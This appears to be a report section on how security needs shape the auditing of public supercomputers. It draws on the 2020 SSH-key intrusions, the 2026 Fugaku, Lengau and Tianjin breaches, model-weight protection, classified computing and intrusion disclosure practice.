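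## How security needs limit and support auditing

Operators also withhold records for security reasons, because some information that helps auditors would help intruders too. Intruders do target public supercomputers. In May 2020 they attacked nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres in Switzerland, Germany and the UK, according to *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The security company Duo counted at least one American victim as well.

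### The 2020 intrusions

The intruders moved between centres with stolen SSH keys. An SSH key is a pair of files that replaces a password. A researcher keeps the private half and copies the public half to every machine they want to use. Many researchers have accounts at several centres, and some leave a private key on one supercomputer so that they can log in to the next from there. Anyone who takes over the first machine can copy that key and log in to the second as the researcher. Davenport (2026), who led the University of Bath's response, points out in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* that a centre cannot find out whether its users protect their private keys properly.

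The first warning reached Bath late on 11 May, in an email with an uninformative subject line. Bath had no incident plan for its supercomputer, Balena, and the manager who ran it was on paternity leave. Two days later the team found that the mail system was treating their messages about the incident as spam. The team took Balena offline that afternoon, 40 hours after the first warning, and reopened it nine days later.

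The incident at ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, lasted from 11 to 21 May, according to the *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020). All users had to set a new password and upload a new key, which raised routine account requests from 226 in April to 2,476 in May.

ARCHER's published statistics barely show the outage. Simpson and colleagues report 80 per cent utilisation for May, compared with 83 per cent for April, though the incident took up about a third of the month. The figure may count only the days when users had access, or jobs already in the queue may have kept the machine busy. An auditor doing compute accounting would have to find out which explanation is correct. The operator also lost no money that quarter, because its contractual performance measures covered answering the phone, closing queries and registering users.

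#### What the logs and warnings achieved

DefenseMirror's *Supercomputers in Research Institutes across Germany, UK Hacked* reports that the operators of NEMO, a cluster in Freiburg, said the attack there may have begun on 9 January. That was four months before most centres noticed anything. An operator that deleted its logs after 90 days could not have looked back that far.

Logs were less useful elsewhere. One British centre found that its intruder had used two files, one to gain root access and another that was probably a toolkit for altering logs. If the intruders also altered logs at Bath, Balena's logs were poor evidence. On 19 May, Davenport told the university that there was no evidence either way on whether the intruders had taken anything.

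The incident response team of EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, examined two of the intrusions. WeLiveSecurity (2020) reported that the team found stolen SSH credentials and software for mining the cryptocurrency Monero, but could not confirm how the thieves had got the credentials. Davenport suspects that the mining was camouflage.

Warnings from other centres did more than the logs to stop the attack spreading, although they took roundabout routes. ARCHER's manufacturer, Cray, recognised a trace on the machine because another site had warned it what to look for. According to Davenport, that warning went from the Jülich centre in Germany to Cray's German office, then to its British office, and then to Edinburgh. Bath received a list of traces about nine hours after its administrator concluded that intruders were in Balena. Davenport complains that the regional centres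 kept information to themselves, which left universities without a connection to them much worse off.

Some operators were more open. A German university named the suspicious files on a public web page so that any administrator could check for them (RPTU, *World-wide attack on HPC infrastructure*, 2020). The Flemish centres found nothing abnormal on their clusters but still cancelled every key users uploaded before 20 May (VSC, *Security measures 20 May 2020*, 2020). They could take this precaution because other centres had reported their incidents.

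### Fugaku and other recent cases

Six years later, stolen keys were a problem again. Intruders entered the network of Fugaku, RIKEN's supercomputer in Kobe, between 10 and 13 November 2026. They came in through a public web page that displayed the machine's current status, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026). The page was meant for transparency, but the intruders used its connection to the internal network to get in.

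RIKEN first announced that the intruders might have copied the names and email addresses of up to 4,222 Fugaku users. The same login system included up to 375 users of Rikyu, RIKEN's new 1,600-GPU AI supercomputer. RIKEN then searched its logs again, partly with AI, and found that the intruders had also reached Fugaku users' postal addresses and telephone numbers. They had taken 430 credentials for other centres and cloud services, 233 of which had no passphrase, according to 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026). The records of users' identity checks listed only the type of document each person had shown. A centre can show an auditor that it checked someone's identity without keeping a copy of their passport.

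In late May 2026, a breach affected Lengau, a national research supercomputer in South Africa. The science minister blamed vulnerabilities in an ageing system with some parts that manufacturers no longer fully supported, according to Mzekandaba (2026) in *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed*.

A much larger theft may have taken place in China. Yee (2026) reports in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* that someone offered to sell more than 10 petabytes of data, allegedly from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. CNN could not verify where the data came from, though several experts who saw samples thought they were genuine.

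### Where auditors and security teams want the same things

Security staff and auditors both need to know who did what. A job record with the username mferreira is enough for an auditor who wants to charge the right award, but in 2020 an intruder could have been using such an account. The login record would show whether the session came from the user's own university or from an unfamiliar network. An auditor who finds a strange job should therefore check the logins before accusing the user.

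Auditing can also help detect intruders. Mining software that runs outside the scheduler uses electricity that can't be attributed to any job, so the node meters that help with compute accounting would reveal it. Measuring outgoing traffic can help too. If the Tianjin thief really removed 10 petabytes over six months, the average rate was about 5 gigabits per second. A weekly traffic total for each account might have exposed the theft, even if nobody looked at the content.

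Separating administrators' duties protects against outsiders as well as dishonest staff. If the person who runs the scheduler cannot delete the second copy of its records, neither can an intruder who steals that person's password. Small centres find it hard to separate these duties. Bath's team consisted of a manager, a system administrator and a research software engineer, so a separate log administrator would have had to come from elsewhere in the university or from another institution.

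Independent testing also serves both groups. In a penetration test, specialists try to break in with the owner's permission and report what they find. A South African MP asked the minister whether independently audited security upgrades had followed the Lengau breach. The question was sensible because an operator that missed a weakness once may well miss it again when checking its own repair.

### How an audit can make a cluster less safe

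A central log is a valuable target for theft because it can show which accounts have broad powers, when administrators are usually offline and which projects hold sensitive data. Davenport calls two ordinary files in a user's SSH folder "the answer to a villain's prayer", because together they list the other systems the user visits and how to get into them. An archive combining the login records of every EuroHPC machine would reveal similar information on a far larger scale. The auditor can reduce the damage from a theft by replacing names with code numbers and storing the key to those numbers separately.

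Auditors' accounts give intruders another way into a cluster. An auditor with a permanent login at ten centres would be the kind of user whose key the 2020 intruders wanted. Sending records to the auditor through a device that only lets data out is safer than giving the auditor an account. If the auditor has to inspect something on the machine, the operator can open a temporary read-only account and log what the auditor does.

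The same precaution would make a status page much safer. The cluster can send a finished page to a web server that has no route back. RIKEN has required that its public services be separated from the management network before Fugaku restarts.

### Can a secure system have a public design?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system except the key. Engineers have since applied this idea to computers. Many people know a system's design, and the design is hard to change, so a system that relies on keeping it secret will fail once someone reveals it. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find mistakes. On this view, a public cluster can safely publish its login rules, how its zones are separated, and how its logs are copied.

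The principle applies to a system's design, such as a rule that administrators must use two forms of identification, but not to every fact about the system. If the login nodes are missing the March security fix, for example, disclosing this before the operator installs the fix mostly helps attackers.

| Detail | What it tells outsiders | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Security rules and general design | Whether the protections make sense | From the start |
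| How long the operator keeps each type of log | What a later audit could still find | From the start |
| Average delay before urgent fixes | Whether maintenance works | Every year |
| Flaws found in tests | What went wrong | After the repair, in general terms |
| Software versions and patch levels | Little that the average delay does not | Not while in use |
| Internal addresses and network layout | Very little | Never |

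Keeping patch levels secret protects a cluster less than operators may think. Any of Fugaku's thousands of users could probably look up the operating system version after logging in, and so could someone with a stolen key. Even so, the auditor should see the current list of patch levels, because an operator that is behind on fixes has a reason to call the list sensitive.

#### What better AI hackers change

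Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The research group found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

If AI mainly speeds up turning known flaws into working attacks, rather than finding new flaws, then publishing a cluster's patch level becomes more dangerous, because attackers can use it to choose which known flaws to try. The risk of publishing the cluster's general design increases much less, since an attacker would still have to find a flaw in it.

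Supercomputers are slow to update. The University of Bath updated its Balena machine about once a year, and emptying it of jobs could take a week or more. If a flaw becomes public at a random point in a yearly cycle, it stays open for six months on average. A monthly cycle, like ARCHER's maintenance days, cuts that to about two weeks, which may still be too long against an attacker who needs only a day to exploit the flaw. Bath gave its next machine duplicate head nodes so that staff could update one set while users worked on the other. Davenport thinks the 2020 attack used a flaw for which no fix yet existed, so faster updates would probably not have stopped it.

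Attackers can also search for exposed systems without the operator's help. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 5 November 2026, five days before the Fugaku intrusion began, the Japanese government warned that attackers were surveying public websites on a large scale and were probably using AI. RIKEN has not explained exactly how the Fugaku intruders got in, but the warning suggests that keeping quiet about a weak web page protects it for less time than it used to.

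As AI systems get better at hacking, the case for frequent outside testing grows stronger. A yearly penetration test shows how secure the cluster was on one day, whereas automated tools could repeat the simpler attacks after every update. Testing has its own risks. A careless test can crash a month-long job, so testers could run the riskier experiments on a small separate system, like the test and development system that ARCHER's successor had before its main machine arrived. Attackers could also use the results as a list of targets, but only the auditor and the people making the repairs need to see them in full.

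### Protecting a model's weights

Anyone who copies a trained model's weights (its parameters) has the model. A model with 400 billion parameters, the minimum for the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A thief could copy it in about 11 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, described 38 ways to steal weights and recommended keeping copies on a few closely monitored systems that few people can access. A research cluster with thousands of users is far more open than that. A company can reserve whole nodes so that no one else's programs run on them, but its files still pass through shared storage, and administrators can read them unless the company encrypts them.

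The advice to limit copies of the weights also conflicts with re-running a sample of a job, because the checkpoints that an auditor loads contain the weights. The simplest solution is to re-run the sample on the same cluster and let the auditor take away the test results and hashes but not the weights.

Not every model needs this much protection. EUROPA's consortium intends to release its model as open source, so a thief would gain only a few months of early access. A more serious danger is that an intruder secretly alters the weights before release, because everyone who downloads the model would get the altered version. The consortium could detect changes made after training by recording a hash of the weights as soon as training ends.

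### National-security work on public machines

The Tianjin centre served more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies, and the stolen samples appeared to include documents marked "secret". If the reports are right, a single intrusion exposed both civilian and military work.

The usual remedy is to separate sensitive work from other work on the cluster. In a scheduler, however, a partition may be only a named group of nodes that shares its administrators and storage with the rest of the cluster. If root access on one node can amount to root access on all of them, such a partition does not keep anyone out. A secure partition needs its own login nodes, storage and management systems. SURF, which runs the Dutch national supercomputer, built a special platform because the machine's normal security satisfied most academic users but not those who worked with highly sensitive data, according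 to *Secure Platform for Processing Sensitive Data on Shared HPC Systems* (2021).

The US Department of Energy goes further and generally runs classified work on separate machines. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, El Capitan simulates nuclear weapons on a classified network, while a smaller machine of the same design, Tuolumne, is used for unclassified research. Los Alamos has ordered a similar pair, called Mission and Vision. In 2025 Los Alamos also installed OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer and moved the machine to a classified network, so the laboratory now has to protect OpenAI's model weights as well as government secrets.

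When a machine moves to classified work like this, outsiders immediately lose the ability to see how any of its computing time is used. The operator can still publish the date of the move and the number of accelerators. If the invented cluster set aside 500 of its 5,000 accelerators for classified work, the public accounts could show them as one line of 360,000 accelerator-hours a month. Someone has to check what those hours were used for, or the director could run the friend's job on those accelerators.

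#### Cleared auditors and classified annexes

Anyone who audits classified jobs needs a security clearance, and the Government Accountability Office has auditors who hold one. They can work on site, compare the classified job records with the approved projects, and write two reports. The public report gives the conclusions and the number of hours examined. A classified annex gives the details to the funder and the responsible committee in Congress, so at least some people outside the department could notice if it contradicts the public report.

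Under American law, the head of each agency chooses who carries out the yearly security evaluation of its national security systems. An agency could pick a strict evaluator, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that it did.

The Energy Department's inspector general publishes a yearly evaluation of unclassified systems. It leaves out site names and details of their weaknesses, which the inspector general gives to the sites themselves. Readers might learn that some laboratories were slow to install fixes, but not which ones. These omissions are reasonable until the weaknesses are repaired. After that, they mostly protect reputations, and the inspector general could name the sites.

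#### The Genesis Mission

These arrangements will matter to many more users under the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025 to build a shared AI platform for science from the Energy Department's supercomputers, secure cloud services and federal datasets. By the end of that year, the department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Academic research, company models and national-security projects may all use parts of the same platform.

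The order requires the platform to meet the rules on classification, supply chains and federal cybersecurity, and calls for careful vetting of users. It also asks the energy secretary to report to the president each year on the platform's status, users and partnerships with companies. The first report was due in November 2026. The order does not require a public version of the report or an outside check of the computing records behind it. The department could add both without exposing secrets by publishing the computing hours for each broad type of user and letting cleared auditors check the totals.

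### When to tell people about an intrusion

The Fugaku case shows that news of an intrusion can reach the people who need it in different ways. RIKEN confirmed the intrusion at 4.33 pm on 13 November 2026, and 日本時事新聞 lists the steps RIKEN took next.

| Who heard | How long after confirmation |
|---|---|
| Science ministry | 4 hours |
| Partner organisations in the national computing network | 42 hours |
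| Users | 48 hours |
| Privacy regulator | 73 hours |

The public announcement came on 16 November, the third day. RIKEN informed the ministry and cut off outside access within 12 hours. But the intruders were trying stolen credentials on other systems, and the partner centres were among those that could block them, so 42 hours was a long delay. RIKEN may not have known at first that the intruders had taken keys, or staff may have made informal calls before the official notice.

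Immediate disclosure suits information that other people can act on, such as a warning to cancel any key stored on the compromised machine. The first messages will contain mistakes. RIKEN had to correct its announcement four days later, when it found that the intruders had reached more personal data than it had reported. Other operators would still rather cancel a few keys unnecessarily than receive a complete account after the intruder has broken into their systems. A public announcement can follow within days, once the operator has closed the intruder's route in. Announcing the breach earlier could alert the intruder.

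Delayed disclosure suits the technical explanation. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. A cluster operator could do the same and set a fixed publication date so that the delay does not become permanent.

Some classified systems require disclosure to be restricted to auditors and government agencies, but this restriction harms people outside those agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped coordinate the response to the 2020 intrusions. When the University of Bath reopened its Balena cluster that May, its staff did not know which flaw the intruders had used to gain root access, so they could not be sure they had fixed it. Davenport writes that people without access to classified information still didn't know in June 2026.
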